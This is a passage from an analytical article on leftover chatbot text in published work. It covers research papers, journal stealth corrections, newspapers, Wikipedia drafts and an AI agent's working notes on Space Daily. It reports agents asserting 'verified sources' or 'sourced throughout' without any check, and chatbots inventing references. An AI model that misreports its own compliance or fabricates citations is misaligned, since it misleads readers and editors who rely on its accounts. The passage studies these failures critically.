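- *Resources Policy* put the chatbot's text in brackets, also without a declaration.
- The *European Journal of Mass Spectrometry* announced that the acknowledgements now disclosed the use of ChatGPT. Glynn found no such disclosure in the article, which still contained the chatbot's text.
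- The COVID-19 review with the phrase "As of my last knowledge update" received an erratum that declared the use of Grammarly and QuillBot, two writing tools. The phrase stayed in the article.

The fifth notice, in *Information Fusion*, did bring the article into line with the policy. But before publishing the notice, the journal had revised the article without telling anyone.

### Stealth corrections

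When a journal changes a published paper, standard practice is to attach a notice explaining what changed and why, according to Physics World. *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2024) uses "stealth correction" for a change made after publication with no correction note or other sign that the article is different.

The project began in March 2024, when René Aquarius, a neurosurgery researcher in the Netherlands, used PubPeer to question a figure in a 2016 paper on the blood-brain barrier. An author replied that the team was checking the original data. A month later the paper had a new figure but no notice of the change, according to Retraction Watch's *'Stealth corrections'* (2024). The journal, also published by Elsevier, issued a formal correction in July.

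Aquarius and colleagues examined papers that people had criticized on PubPeer or social media, and found 131 with silent changes to figures, text, author names, ethics statements or other details. This count doesn't show how common the practice is, because spotting a silent change requires a copy of the earlier version, which few people keep, and because 76 of the 131 papers came from one journal, the *Journal of the Balkan Union of Oncology*.

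Cabanac told Retraction Watch that journals had also been quietly removing traces of ChatGPT. Glynn counted five stealth corrections among the papers in his collection. Predatory Publishing, a website about questionable journals, described an Elsevier paper from which the words "regenerate response" had disappeared. The publisher added neither a notice nor a statement that the authors had used AI. The paper therefore still broke the rule on declaring AI use, but new readers could no longer see any reason to suspect it.

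Julia Rohrer, a psychologist who wasn't involved in the study, didn't mind journals silently making trivial repairs, and gave the example of a missing middle initial in one of her own papers. But she found the silent removal of ChatGPT markers particularly concerning, along with the removal of figures and authors. The distinction is reasonable. Unlike a missing initial, a ChatGPT button label is evidence of how the authors worked, even though it never belonged in the paper. Cabanac wanted journals to ask authors who left such markers how much they had used ChatGPT and whether they had checked what it wrote.

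The publishers disputed parts of the study. MDPI, which publishes *Toxins*, broadly agreed with it and said it had started publicly announcing small changes as "minor corrections". But it denied that removing an article from a special issue on its website counts as a stealth correction. Elsevier's spokesperson said, "We do not correct articles without a formal notice", and promised to investigate the papers on the list.

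Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues (2026), in *Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity*, added 32 papers, for a total of 163. MDPI accounted for 19 of the new cases, mostly articles moved out of special issues in 2024, and the researchers found no recent ones. Three others were Elsevier papers in which someone had silently replaced an image, which the researchers believe directly contradicts the publisher's statement. Elsevier retracted all three between 4 and 12 months after critics noticed the change. The researchers want publishers to use submission systems that log every alteration publicly, to make silent changes impossible.

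## How common leftover text is in research papers

Almost all the evidence on how often leftover text appears in papers comes from phrase searches, the method that exposed the fox8 bots on Twitter. In March 2024, David Crotty reported in The Scholarly Kitchen that he had found four suspect articles this way among about 5.7 million. Others have found dozens or hundreds, mostly by trying more phrases and searching less selective databases.

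Researchers were searching papers for telltale wording before ChatGPT existed. *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, 2021) collected strange substitutes for standard terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence, which suggested that authors had put text through rewording software. It also cited an estimate that 4.29 of every million published papers were randomly generated and meaningless.

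### How a phrase search goes wrong

Many of the search results are papers about chatbots, which quote chatbot replies on purpose. A search for Crotty's three phrases returned 19 results, and 15 of them were papers about ChatGPT or AI. People can also say things like "certainly, here is" themselves. According to the news site Science in Poland, Artur Strzelecki of the University of Economics in Katowice found a few of the phrases in papers from before ChatGPT, mostly in dialogue quoted by qualitative studies.

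A searcher can deal with this by opening every result, which is slow, or by excluding every paper that mentions ChatGPT, as Strzelecki did. The second method also removes some genuine cases, such as a paper about ChatGPT in the classroom that was itself written with ChatGPT and still contains the chatbot's opening line.

The choice of database makes an even bigger difference. Google Scholar collects anything on the web that looks like a research paper, for instance by having an abstract and references, instead of working from a list of approved journals. When Crotty looked at other people's Google Scholar results, the first few pages were largely preprints, book chapters, uploads to the networking site ResearchGate and items from obscure websites. 404 Media's *Scientific Journals Are Publishing Papers With AI-Generated Text* reported 115 results on Google Scholar for "As of my last knowledge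 update". Crotty searched for the same phrase in Dimensions, a more selective database, and got six results.

Searches of selective databases also miss any text the databases don't hold. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, tried to gather abstracts for 1.84 million engineering articles from two open databases. He got them for 99 percent of the articles from the publisher MDPI, 36 percent of Elsevier's, 22 percent of Springer's and 3 percent of the Royal Society of Chemistry's. Anyone searching those abstracts for chatbot phrases would miss most of the articles from Elsevier, which published both of the papers that caused the uproar in 2024. Even a search of complete abstracts would have missed the battery paper, because its leftover text was in the introduction.

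Publication dates in search results can also be wrong. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* reported that "as of my last knowledge update" appeared once in 2020 and 136 times in 2022 in results from four large databases. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of 2022, so it can hardly account for all 136. Some of the papers may have had false or mistaken dates, and the magazine couldn't filter out studies of AI models.

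More work can reduce all of these problems except the last, since nobody can search for a phrase they haven't thought of. People noticed the well-known phrases by chance in 2023 or early 2024. These phrases are in English, and several come from versions of ChatGPT that no longer exist. Gray (2024), in *ChatGPT "contamination"*, adds that authors can defeat the search by deleting the phrases. Teixeira da Silva (2024), in *The Detection of ChatGPT's Textual Crumb Trails is an Unsustainable Solution*, concludes that journals can't rely on such traces for long.

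### Four articles in 5.7 million

Crotty limited his search to research articles published after November 2022, leaving out preprints, book chapters and meeting abstracts. A search for "Certainly, here is" returned ten articles, eight of them about ChatGPT. "As of my last knowledge update" returned six, four of them about ChatGPT. "I don't have access to real-time data" returned three, all about ChatGPT or AI. That leaves four suspect articles at most, or about one in 1.4 million.

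This count covers only three exact phrases, so it doesn't measure how often "Regenerate response" or "as an AI language model" appears. Crotty's search also missed the two Elsevier papers that had prompted it, apparently because Dimensions hadn't indexed them yet.

Crotty then used Retraction Watch's list of papers with signs of ChatGPT writing, which was based on a wider set of clues and had 77 items at the time. He removed 5 book chapters, 11 preprints and 16 conference papers, and gave the resulting failure rate as 0.00056 percent. That figure is wrong, because it is the 32 removed items as a share of 5.7 million articles. The 45 remaining items come to 0.00079 percent, or about one article in 127,000.

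The mistake makes little difference to Crotty's argument that the numbers hardly amounted to a crisis. However, the list produced 11 times as many articles as the three phrases did for the same period, and there is no reason to think the list was complete.

45 in 5.7 million is about 8 per million, roughly double the older estimate for randomly generated nonsense papers. Both numbers depend on how hard people looked. Gray, also writing in March 2024, estimated that obviously nonhuman phrases had exposed a few dozen papers, compared with several million published each year.

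### Strzelecki's and Haider's searches of Google Scholar

Strzelecki searched Google Scholar for a longer list of typical ChatGPT phrases, looking only at English-language papers that neither mentioned ChatGPT nor declared using it. The label "regenerate response" alone appeared more than a hundred times. Of the papers he found, 89 were in peer-reviewed journals ranked in the top half of Scopus, a selective database, by a citation measure called CiteScore.

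Strzelecki's 89 is much higher than Crotty's four, even though he searched a smaller and more prestigious set of journals. He used more phrases and searched later. He also searched Google Scholar and used Scopus only to decide which journals counted, which gave him Google Scholar's broad coverage without its low standards for inclusion. This seems a better design than searching a selective database directly. Science in Poland doesn't report how many papers those journals published, so we can't calculate a rate from the 89.

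Haider and colleagues (2024) sampled papers from Google Scholar that contained at least one of two common chatbot phrases. They read and coded the papers, and judged that about two-thirds were at least partly produced through undisclosed and potentially deceptive chatbot use. Brewminate republished the study as *GPT-fabricated papers are showing up on Google Scholar*.

So about a third of the papers had some other explanation. The proportion was much higher in Crotty's search, where 15 of the 19 results were innocent. This may be because journals in Dimensions publish more studies of ChatGPT and fewer careless papers, but 19 results are too few to tell. A raw count of Google Scholar results, such as the 115, is likely to include many innocent papers.

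Haider and colleagues also looked for copies of the suspect papers in repositories, archives and citation databases, and on social media. Copies make the papers harder to count because the same one can appear several times under different addresses.

### What the Academ-AI collection contains

Academ-AI, maintained by Alex Glynn at the University of Louisville, is the largest collection that describes its cases in detail. Glynn searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "as an AI language model" and "don't have access to real-time", added cases from the Retraction Watch list, and examined each result by hand. The first analysis, from November 2024, covers 500 cases, of which 449 are journal articles and 51 are conference papers. A revision in November 2025 covers 768. The figures below are for the first 500.

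Glynn included a paper if it contained wording characteristic of a chatbot, or if its authors or publisher had stated that AI was used without being declared. A few papers met only the second criterion and contain no leftover text. One is an article in a Frontiers journal, retracted after three days, whose AI-generated figures included an anatomically impossible rat. Glynn excluded books, preprints, technical reports, and papers whose context explained the suspicious wording.

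Papers dated before 2022 were also excluded, but only if a reputable index such as PubMed confirmed the date, because an unscrupulous publisher can put a false date on a paper. As a result, 6.8 percent of the cases have listed publication dates long before ChatGPT's release.

Glynn used keyword lists to sort the extracts by the features they contained:

| Feature | Share of the 500 cases |
|---|---|
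| The chatbot refers to itself as "I", "me" or "my" | 55.2% |
| Cutoff disclaimer | 49.0% |
| "Certainly, here is" or "Certainly, here are" | 31.8% |
| Advice to consult newer or more authoritative sources | 20.6% |
| The chatbot addresses the user as "you" | 13.8% |
| "Regenerate response" | 11.6% |
| The chatbot calls itself a language model | 8.6% |
| The chatbot says it lacks access to some information | 8.6% |

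The shares add up to almost 200 percent, so the average case had about two of these features. The advice to look elsewhere is especially odd in a published paper. One article in *Medicine*, about immune cell ratios in people with HIV, recommends three times that the reader consult more recent literature.

These shares describe the collection and may not hold for leftover text in general. "Certainly, here are" was one of Glynn's search phrases, which must have helped raise that feature's share to nearly a third. A paper with a different opener, like "Sure! Below is", would get into the collection only if something else in it matched a search. It is more surprising that the chatbot called itself a language model in only 8.6 percent of cases, because Glynn searched for that too. Authors may notice "as an AI language model" more easily than a cutoff date. Or chatbots may use the phrase less often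 when asked to introduce a paper on batteries than when asked to review maternity shorts.

### Publishers, fees and citations

Most of the journal articles came from small or obscure publishers. Major academic publishers published only 13.1 percent, including 5.1 percent from Elsevier and 2.2 percent from Springer. Another 13.8 percent appeared in journals that had no confirmed ISSN, the serial number that identifies a periodical, or that used another journal's number. By contrast, major publishers published 88.2 percent of the conference papers, including 80.4 percent from the engineering institute IEEE.

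Many of these journals charge authors to publish. The median fee was $150 among the 274 articles where Glynn could find the price, but it was $3,039 at the major publishers and $80 at the others.

Glynn then compared journals that had published a case with journals that had not. The Directory of Open Access Journals, a vetted list of journals that are free to read, included 33 of the journals in the collection. Of these, 85 percent charged authors, compared with 34 percent of the other journals in the directory. Among journals that charged, the median price was $1,982 for those in the collection and $842 for the others. A second comparison used 70 journals from a database of citation statistics. Their recent papers had a median of 2.98 citations each, compared with 1.19 for the rest of the database. Glynn finds it paradoxical that the journals making these mistakes earn more for their editorial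 work and have more academic impact.

Journal size is a simpler explanation for at least part of this. The 70 journals published a median of 363 papers in 2023, against 42 for the others. If every journal let leftover text through at the same rate, one that published nearly nine times as many papers would have nearly nine times as many chances to appear in the collection. Large journals also tend to be expensive and well known. The English search phrases could find cases only in papers written in English, and English-language journals generally attract more citations. The comparison shows that high fees and a good citation score don't keep leftover text out, but to show that such journals are worse, Glynn would need the number of cases per thousand papers at each journal.

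The comparison also leaves out most of the collection. Only 18.3 percent of the articles appeared in journals that the citation database covers, and 7.8 percent in journals listed in the directory. The typical Academ-AI article appeared in a cheap journal that is in neither source.

By November 2024, journals had retracted or altered only 15 of the 500 papers, or 3.0 percent. The six retractions came a median of 50 days after publication and the five formal corrections after 120 days, though with so few of each, the difference could be due to chance. Some of the other 485 papers were probably too recent for a journal to have acted. Journals may also have been unaware of some cases, and Glynn doesn't say how many of the publishers knew.

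### Why a collection of cases has no rate

Glynn's collection grew from 500 cases to 768 in a year, which could mean that the problem got worse or equally that Glynn kept looking. The collection includes old papers as well as new ones, so it could have grown even if authors had stopped leaving chatbot text in their papers in 2025.

A rate needs a denominator, which here is the number of papers checked, including those with nothing wrong. A Google Scholar search returns the papers that match, but nobody knows how many papers it searched in full. The Retraction Watch list has the same problem. Crotty took a denominator from Dimensions, but people had found the items on the list in various ways, and some may not be in Dimensions. His second figure is best read as a rough indication of scale.

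The counts also overlap. Glynn took cases from the Retraction Watch list, and Strzelecki searched Google Scholar for many of the phrases Glynn used. Adding their totals would count many papers twice.

Leftover text is too rare to measure by the usual method of reading a random sample of papers. Cokyasar drew a random sample of 12,866 full texts to study changes in engineering vocabulary. If about one paper in 127,000 has leftover text, as the Retraction Watch list suggests, a sample of that size would contain 0.1 cases on average. Finding none would show only that the true rate was probably below one in 4,300. Measuring the rate properly would require searching the full text of millions of papers and reporting both the number of cases and the number of papers searched. In practice, only a large publisher has that access.

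### What share of AI-assisted papers leaves a known trace

The number of known cases can still give a rough idea of how unusual they are among papers written with a chatbot's help. Let $N$ be the number of papers published, $a$ the share that had such help, and $n$ the number of known cases. Then one AI-assisted paper in every

$$\frac{aN}{n}$$

has a trace that somebody has found. Take Crotty's 5.7 million articles and the 45 from the list, and suppose that a tenth of the articles had help from AI. That makes 570,000 articles, and dividing by 45 gives about 12,700. One AI-assisted article in 12,700 would have left a known trace.

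The one-tenth share is an assumption, and the answer changes in proportion to it. If AI helped with only 1 percent of the articles, the result is one in about 1,300, and if it helped with 20 percent, one in about 25,000. The 45 is also too low, because searchers have surely missed some. If they missed nine out of ten, the original figure becomes one in about 1,270. Only extreme assumptions would bring the result near one in a hundred.

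The best evidence on how widely researchers used chatbots in this period comes from Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*. They studied 1,121,912 papers and preprints from January 2020 to September 2024, and they didn't try to decide which individual papers had used AI. They estimated the share of AI-modified sentences in a whole body of text from how often different words appeared. The idea is that the text is a mixture,

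$$P(\text{word}) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{human}}(\text{word}) + \alpha\,P_{\text{AI}}(\text{word}),$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of sentences that a chatbot substantially modified. Suppose that people use a certain word in 1 sentence out of 1,000 and chatbots use it in 11. If it turns up in 3 out of 1,000 sentences published in some month, then $\alpha$ is about 20 percent. One word would give a very unreliable answer, so the method combines a large number of them.

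Liang and colleagues got the human frequencies from papers written in 2020 and the AI frequencies from text they generated with a model. To test the method, they mixed the two kinds of text in known proportions, from 0 to 25 percent AI text, using human papers from 2022. The estimates were always within 3.5 percentage points of the true share.

By September 2024, $\alpha$, the estimated share of sentences modified by a language model, had reached 22.5 percent in the abstracts of computer science preprints and 18.0 percent in electrical engineering, compared with 7.7 percent in mathematics and 8.9 percent in 15 journals from the *Nature* group. The estimates for November 2022, before ChatGPT was available, were already 2 to 4 percent, so a few points of each estimate are probably false alarms. In computer science, the estimates were higher for abstracts, introductions and conclusions than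 for the methods and experiments sections.

A tenth is a reasonable assumption next to these numbers, but they measure the share of AI text rather than the share of papers that contain any. A share of 22.5 percent could mean that a chatbot rewrote nearly a quarter of the abstracts completely, or that it rewrote about a quarter of the sentences in every abstract. The share of papers with some AI text could therefore be much higher than $\alpha$. Liang and colleagues also excluded basic corrections of spelling and grammar, although asking a chatbot for those can leave a button label in the text as easily as asking for a new introduction. On the other hand, most of Crotty's articles came out in 2023, when use was lower than in September 2024.

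Newer studies of vocabulary point to much more use of chatbots. Cokyasar tracked 31 words that language models overuse, such as "delve" and "intricate". From March 2023 to December 2025 they appeared in engineering abstracts 82 percent more often than their earlier trend predicted, and by 2025 they appeared about twice as often. Four equally formal words that models aren't known to favor, including "moreover" and "holistic", became less common, so a general drift toward formal prose doesn't explain the rise. In the full texts the 31 words were up by 99 percent. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, tracked 12 such words across six databases and found that use of "delve" had increased by 1,500 percent.

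A rise in "delve" doesn't directly show how many papers were written with AI. As *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) explains, working that out requires knowing how common such words would have been without language models, which nobody has been able to observe since November 2022. Every estimate, including the headline figure for astronomy, therefore relies on a statistical model. Astronomers also may not be typical of researchers. But if close to half of all papers now have help from AI, the share of those with a visible trace is probably even smaller than the worked example suggests, unless authors have become much more careless.

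Authors' declarations of AI use can't replace these estimates. Cokyasar found statements of AI writing assistance in 3.7 percent of engineering articles from 2025, and four in five of them came from one publisher. Researchers at Peking University found only 76 such statements in more than 75,000 papers published since 2023, or about one for every 40 papers in which they suspected AI use, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026).

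### Link tags and invented references in 2026

Other traces have replaced the phrases from 2023 and 2024. ChatGPT can add the tag "utm_source=chatgpt.com" to the end of a link it provides, so that the website can identify where its visitor came from. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) reports that a Google Scholar search for that tag returned nearly 17,000 results.

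Like the old "Regenerate response" label, the tag comes from the product and means nothing to the final reader. It is probably so much more common because people don't proofread web addresses. An author who would notice "Certainly, here is" can easily paste a long link into a bibliography without looking at the end of it.

Bienz and colleagues regard the tag as a strong indication that ChatGPT generated the citation. It may be weaker evidence that ChatGPT wrote the text, because a researcher who uses it as a search engine, reads the source and copies the address will leave the same tag as one who has it write the whole paragraph. The 17,000 results also come from Google Scholar, which includes preprints and stray uploads, and Bienz and colleagues don't report having checked them. Among the conference papers they examined closely, they found one citation with the tag, in a paper that declared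 the use of AI, but only for grammar.

Their main subject was references to papers that don't exist, which chatbots are known to invent. Leftover text had already exposed such references in a *PLOS ONE* article, where the button label "regenerate response" appeared in the reference list. This prompted a check of the whole list, and 18 of the 76 references seemed to be imaginary. The journal retracted the article. Glynn points out that without the label, the invented references might never have been found.

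Bienz and colleagues searched for invented references in the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four conferences on high-performance computing. They used software to compare each reference with several online databases, then checked by hand any it couldn't match. They found no untraceable titles in the 2021 papers, but in 2025 they found 38, spread across 13 of 353 papers and all four conferences. The 38 include titles that merely reworded a real one, and the researchers can't prove that a chatbot was responsible for any of them. Still, it is hard to think of another reason for the increase.

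The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* describes a much larger study in *The Lancet*, which does give a rate. Maxim Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title was not in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar. They found at least one fabricated reference in 2,810 papers, or about one in 880. The rate was flat through 2023, then rose steeply to more than 12 times its earlier level.

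One in 880 is far below the one in 27 that Bienz and colleagues found, but the two studies cover different fields, and the larger one, by Topaz's team, includes 2023, when such references were still rare. Its test is also more lenient, because Topaz's team would have counted an invented reference as real if it had got into the records of a service like Google Scholar. Bienz and colleagues mention that this can happen once invented references are published, and that other authors then pick them up in good faith.

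Even the lower rate is more than a hundred times the rate of leftover text implied by the Retraction Watch list. Part of the gap must come from the method, since software can check every reference in an archive, while a phrase search finds only the wording someone thought to look for. Authors are also less likely to catch an invented reference, because they have to look it up, whereas they can spot a chatbot's "Certainly" just by reading their own paper.

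## Closing offers and agents' working notes in print, 2025 and 2026

The phrases that searchers counted in research papers, such as "Certainly, here is" and "As of my last knowledge update", come mostly from the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. In a well-known case from November 12, 2025, Dawn, Pakistan's leading English-language newspaper, printed a business story about car sales that ended with a different kind of leftover text, a chatbot's offer to write another version of the story.

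### Closing offers in two newsrooms

The story's headline was "Auto sales rev up in October". Mothership's *Pakistan news outlet admits to using AI to edit article* (2025) quotes the extra paragraph at the end, which starts "If you want, I can also create an even snappier 'front-page style' version". The chatbot also offered punchy statistics and an infographic-ready layout, then asked, "Do you want me to do that next?" Readers of the printed paper noticed the mistake, and it soon spread on social media.

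The next day, Dawn published *Regret* (2025), a notice signed by the editor. It acknowledges that someone had used AI to edit the report, in violation of the newspaper's AI policy, and that the report had carried "AI-generated artefact text from the editing process". It adds that Dawn had removed this text from the digital version and was investigating.

Dawn's policy prohibits using AI to generate or edit news stories, according to Mothership. Editing the story with AI therefore broke the policy, and the closing offer revealed it. Elsevier's journals, by contrast, allowed authors to use a chatbot if they declared it. Dawn was much faster and more open than most of the journals in Glynn's collection.

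The notice leaves out how much the AI changed. "Even snappier" suggests that the version above the offer was already meant to be snappy, in which case the chatbot did more than fix the grammar. The notice doesn't mention any factual errors or name the tool. Mothership attributes the paragraph to ChatGPT because of its style, which is a reasonable guess.

The chatbot had evidently identified the text as a newspaper story, since it mentioned the front page and recommended the new version for "maximum reader impact". But it ended with a question that only the user could answer. A model can therefore correctly identify a draft's readers and still add text meant for the user.

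A closing offer is probably easier to miss than an opener. Someone who pastes a reply into a page sees the top first, and the offer comes after the last paragraph of a story they may feel they already know. The offer is also harder to find with a phrase search, because "If you want, I can also" is ordinary English and the results would include interviews, novels and customer service pages.

Sweden's public broadcaster, SVT, seems to have made a similar mistake in early 2026. According to Fria Tider, a partisan Swedish news site plainly hostile to SVT, a short item on the broadcaster's website ended by offering to make the text shorter, more neutral, or suitable for a news brief or a school assignment. Fria Tider reports that SVT later removed the item. This case is much less certain than Dawn's, because Dawn confirmed its mistake, while the SVT case depends on Fria Tider's account alone.

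Chatbots suggest variations like these whatever the text is like, so Fria Tider reads too much into the offer when it jokes that the chatbot wanted SVT to be a little more neutral next time. If the quotation is accurate, the mention of a school assignment suggests that nobody had told this chatbot it was writing for a broadcaster.

### Advice to the user in Wikipedia drafts

Wikipedia is a good place to see how leftover chatbot text has changed, because it keeps dated past versions of its pages. Its advice page on signs of AI writing has a section on text meant for the chatbot's user, with examples from August 2023 to August 2026.

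An August 2025 draft about a company called CureMD contains a closing offer much like Dawn's. The chatbot offered to help the user submit the article to Wikipedia and to guide them "step-by-step through that too". The offer is under the "References" heading, above the chatbot's footnotes, so a user who checked only the last few lines of the page would not have seen it.

Other examples contain advice instead of an offer. In March 2025 an editor included a reminder to keep the new material neutral and well sourced in text added to the article on the Chinese city of Foshan. Two months later, someone added a passage to the article on Ronco Canavese, an Italian village, that recommended including photographs of the village's forge and scenery. The passage never uses the word "you" and reads smoothly enough that a hurried editor could mistake it for part of the draft.

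The examples from 2026 are longer and more practical:

- In April, a draft about Gurmukh Singh Jeet included a section that began "Delete this section before submission". It told the user what to say if a reviewer questioned the sources.
- In May, a draft about triple-entry accounting came with seven numbered submission notes. One of them praised a diagram "uploaded by the user" and explained what had to happen before it could appear on the site.
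- In August, a draft about a YouTube channel called Pixaroo had a section headed "Before creating a real Wikipedia page". It advised the user that the channel should ideally have more than 100,000 subscribers and coverage in independent news sources.

The April draft shows that labeling leftover text is not enough to get it removed. The chatbot had plainly marked the section for deletion, and the user submitted it anyway. In the accounting draft, the notes were in hidden comments, which ordinary readers don't see but people editing the page do, including the volunteers who review drafts. Some of the advice was also wrong. The user had a conflict of interest, and the notes included advice to report it to the relevant noticeboard after submitting the draft.

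This kind of text reveals more about the user than "Certainly" does. The April draft shows that the user got an answer to an objection before any reviewer raised it. A reviewer who finds that has good reason to look closely at the sources.

There are only about a dozen of these examples, and editors chose them because they illustrate the problem well, so they don't show that advice has replaced openers on Wikipedia. The page's list of phrases to watch for still includes "Certainly!" and "Of course!", along with newer entries such as "You're absolutely right!"

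### Emails, job applications, court filings and novels

The evidence for emails and job applications is anecdotal. It usually comes from people who receive a message containing "[Your Name]" or a closing offer and post a screenshot, which others share. These stories are believable, given how many people ask ChatGPT to write emails, but screenshots are easy to fake, and people share the funniest ones most.

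A phrase search can't do much better, because it needs a collection of texts that the searcher is allowed to search. Google Scholar and Wikipedia are such collections, and Twitter was one when Yang and Menczer found the fox8 bots. Emails are in millions of separate accounts, and each person can search only their own. Email providers could in principle search all the accounts they host, but customers would have good reason to object. An employer that receives thousands of cover letters is in a better position than most, because it could report both how many it had read and how many contained leftover text.

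One of the better-documented emails was sent to students in February 2023 by an office at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, after a shooting at Michigan State University. The office deliberately credited ChatGPT in a line at the bottom. The email went to so many people that it was bound to attract attention, whereas a cover letter with the same line might reach one recruiter, who would put it aside.

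The letters people post on Wikipedia's discussion pages are the closest public equivalent to private email. Wikipedia's advice page quotes a February 2024 request to edit the article on spaghetti. The request opens with "I hope this message finds you well" and continues with a bracketed instruction to describe the section to be edited. A message to a help desk in December 2024 ends "Best regards, [Your Name] and Chloe". In March 2025 someone complained about misinformation in the article on "[Entertainer's Name]".

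In all three messages, the sender asks strangers for something, as in a job application. The placeholders are also where a cover letter would have them. The same mistake probably happens in private letters, but three examples can't show how often.

Court filings are mostly public, and opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to find mistakes in them. The AI problem courts have dealt with most is invented case law, not leftover text. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Opposing lawyers look up citations anyway, so they were likely to discover this. Nobody seems to have published a count of filings that contain openers or closing offers.

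At least one clear case involves a novel. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that readers of *Darkhollow Academy: Year 2*, a fantasy romance by Lena McDonald, had found a sentence in the third chapter that began "I've rewritten the passage to align more with J. Bree's style", referring to another writer in the genre. Like the waist trimmer review on Amazon two years earlier, the sentence revealed the request as well as the use of a chatbot. Many self-published novels are sold only as ebooks, which a general web search doesn't cover, so finding cases depends on readers noticing and complaining.

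### What an agent writes besides the draft

All the cases so far could have come from one person copying one reply. AI agents create more opportunities for the same mistake. A developer or user gives an agent a task, and a program calls the model to work on it. At each step the model may write text, call a tool such as a web search, or do both. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation record, and calls the model again. When a reply contains no tool call, the program normally treats the task as finished.

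An agent that writes a news article produces several kinds of text, but the reader needs only one of them. The wording in this table is illustrative.

| Output | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | "The user wants 800 words, so I should find two more sources." | Working out the next step |
| Progress message | "Next I'll check the launch date." | Telling the user what is happening |
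| Tool input | A search query, or text to save in a file | Giving the tool what it needs |
| Final message | "I've finished the article and saved it as draft.html." | Reporting the result, sometimes with the draft included |

The draft may be in the final message of this record or in a file the agent saved using a tool, and a publishing script has to take it from the right place. If the script joins everything the model wrote, the progress messages end up in the article. If it takes only the final message and the draft is there, any introductory sentence in that message is published too. If the draft is in a file, the same script will publish a message saying the article is finished instead of the article itself.

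Agents also produce more text that could be left in. An ordinary chatbot reply has perhaps one opener and one closing offer, while an agent that comments before each of ten searches has written ten working notes before it starts the article.

The Decoder's *Data2Story turns a CSV file into a verified interactive news article* describes a system from researchers at Oxford and Stanford that uses seven agents to turn a table of data into an online article. The "Detective" searches the web for background, the "Analyst" runs code, and the "Editor" picks the findings the story will focus on. The other four choose the graphics, build the web page, check its layout and link each statement to its source.

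These agents write mostly for one another, but a separate panel shows readers the code or web page behind each statement. The researchers could trace 93 percent of the visible statements this way, compared with 25 percent in human-written articles, partly because journalists rarely publish their code. The researchers stress that a traceable statement can still be wrong.

### The Space Daily article of April 2026

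The clearest known published example of an agent's working notes is in an April 2026 article on the website Space Daily. The article opened with the sentence "Now I have all the verified sources I need." The next sentence was a plan to write the article with "exactly 4-5 inline hyperlinks to real, verified URLs".

The news site Futurism found the article while investigating Brown Brothers Media, which owns the site that ran it. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) published the results on September 17 in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*. The next day, Tobitt (2026) quoted the article's opening in *AI in journalism*, the trade publication Press Gazette's running list of AI mistakes, and credited Futurism with the discovery.

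The two sentences make sense as a message between steps. "Now" indicates that the search for sources had just ended, and the second sentence's opening, "Let me write the article", indicates that the draft came next. The part about links looks like a repetition of the operator's instructions, since a model seems unlikely to choose "exactly 4-5" links by itself. The insistence on real addresses suggests that the operator had had trouble with invented ones.

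An opener like "Certainly" is mainly a courtesy, but this note may have helped the model follow the requirements by restating them just before the draft. If so, a model trained never to write such notes might follow requirements less closely, and it would be better to keep the notes out of the article some other way.

The opening doesn't show exactly what went wrong. A script may have joined the agent's messages, or it may have published a final message that contained both the note and the article. A person could also have copied the text by hand, as it contains nothing like a button label that would settle whether someone did.

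A reader who doesn't recognize an AI agent's writing could easily take "verified sources" as the journalist's assurance that they had checked the facts. The phrase shows only that the model wrote the word "verified". The hidden comments in the triple-entry accounting draft on Wikipedia include a similar assurance, "Neutral tone, sourced throughout". In both cases the model generated a statement that it had followed its instructions, and nothing in the statement lets a reader check whether it had.

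Tangermann (2026), in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer*, describes two Space Daily authors who don't exist: "Dr. Katherine Chen", supposedly a former NASA engineer, and "Dr. James Whitfield", supposedly a researcher at the European Space Agency. The European agency told Futurism it had no record of Whitfield, and the company later admitted that, before May 2026, its sites had used bylines that didn't identify real people and some biographies with false credentials. The article with the working notes dates from that period.

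Few people were available to catch the mistake. Harrison Dupré and Christian counted many thousands of AI-generated articles a month across the company's sites. They estimated its staff at about a dozen, including the three brothers who founded it, according to Ziua News' *Trei frați au construit un imperiu media bazat pe AI* (2026), a Romanian translation of the investigation. If the sites published 5,000 articles a month, twelve people doing nothing but reading them would each have to read about 20 every working day.

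The company told Futurism that AI tools now "assist with research and drafting" and that human editors review and approve articles before publication. That statement describes its policy in September, so an article from April can't disprove it. But Futurism reported that the sites still seemed to be publishing entirely AI-generated articles, including personal essays, under bylines such as "Space Daily Editorial Team".

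The company had begun deleting large numbers of articles when Futurism started asking questions. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that it had stopped publishing, at least temporarily, by the end of September. The sites had relied on Google for most of their readers, and Google seemed to act only after the investigation came out.

The leftover sentences were a small part of Futurism's evidence against Brown Brothers Media, which also included former employees' accounts, false credentials, and articles that closely resembled other outlets' work. Several other AI cases from 2026 on Tobitt's list came to light without any leftover text. The *Financial Times* added a note to a column by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann after learning that AI had condensed it. The investor Stanley Druckenmiller confirmed in an interview that he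 had used AI for a column in *The Wall Street Journal*. The *Mississippi Free Press* only became suspicious of a columnist, who turned out to be fake, when the name on an invoice didn't match.

### Which phrases have become rarer

As of October 2026, Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing named five signs as the most common in newly added AI text:

- Markdown, the formatting code that chatbots use
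- edit summaries written by AI
- disclaimers about the availability and use of sources
- vague statements that one thing is connected with another
- stock phrases emphasizing sources and media coverage

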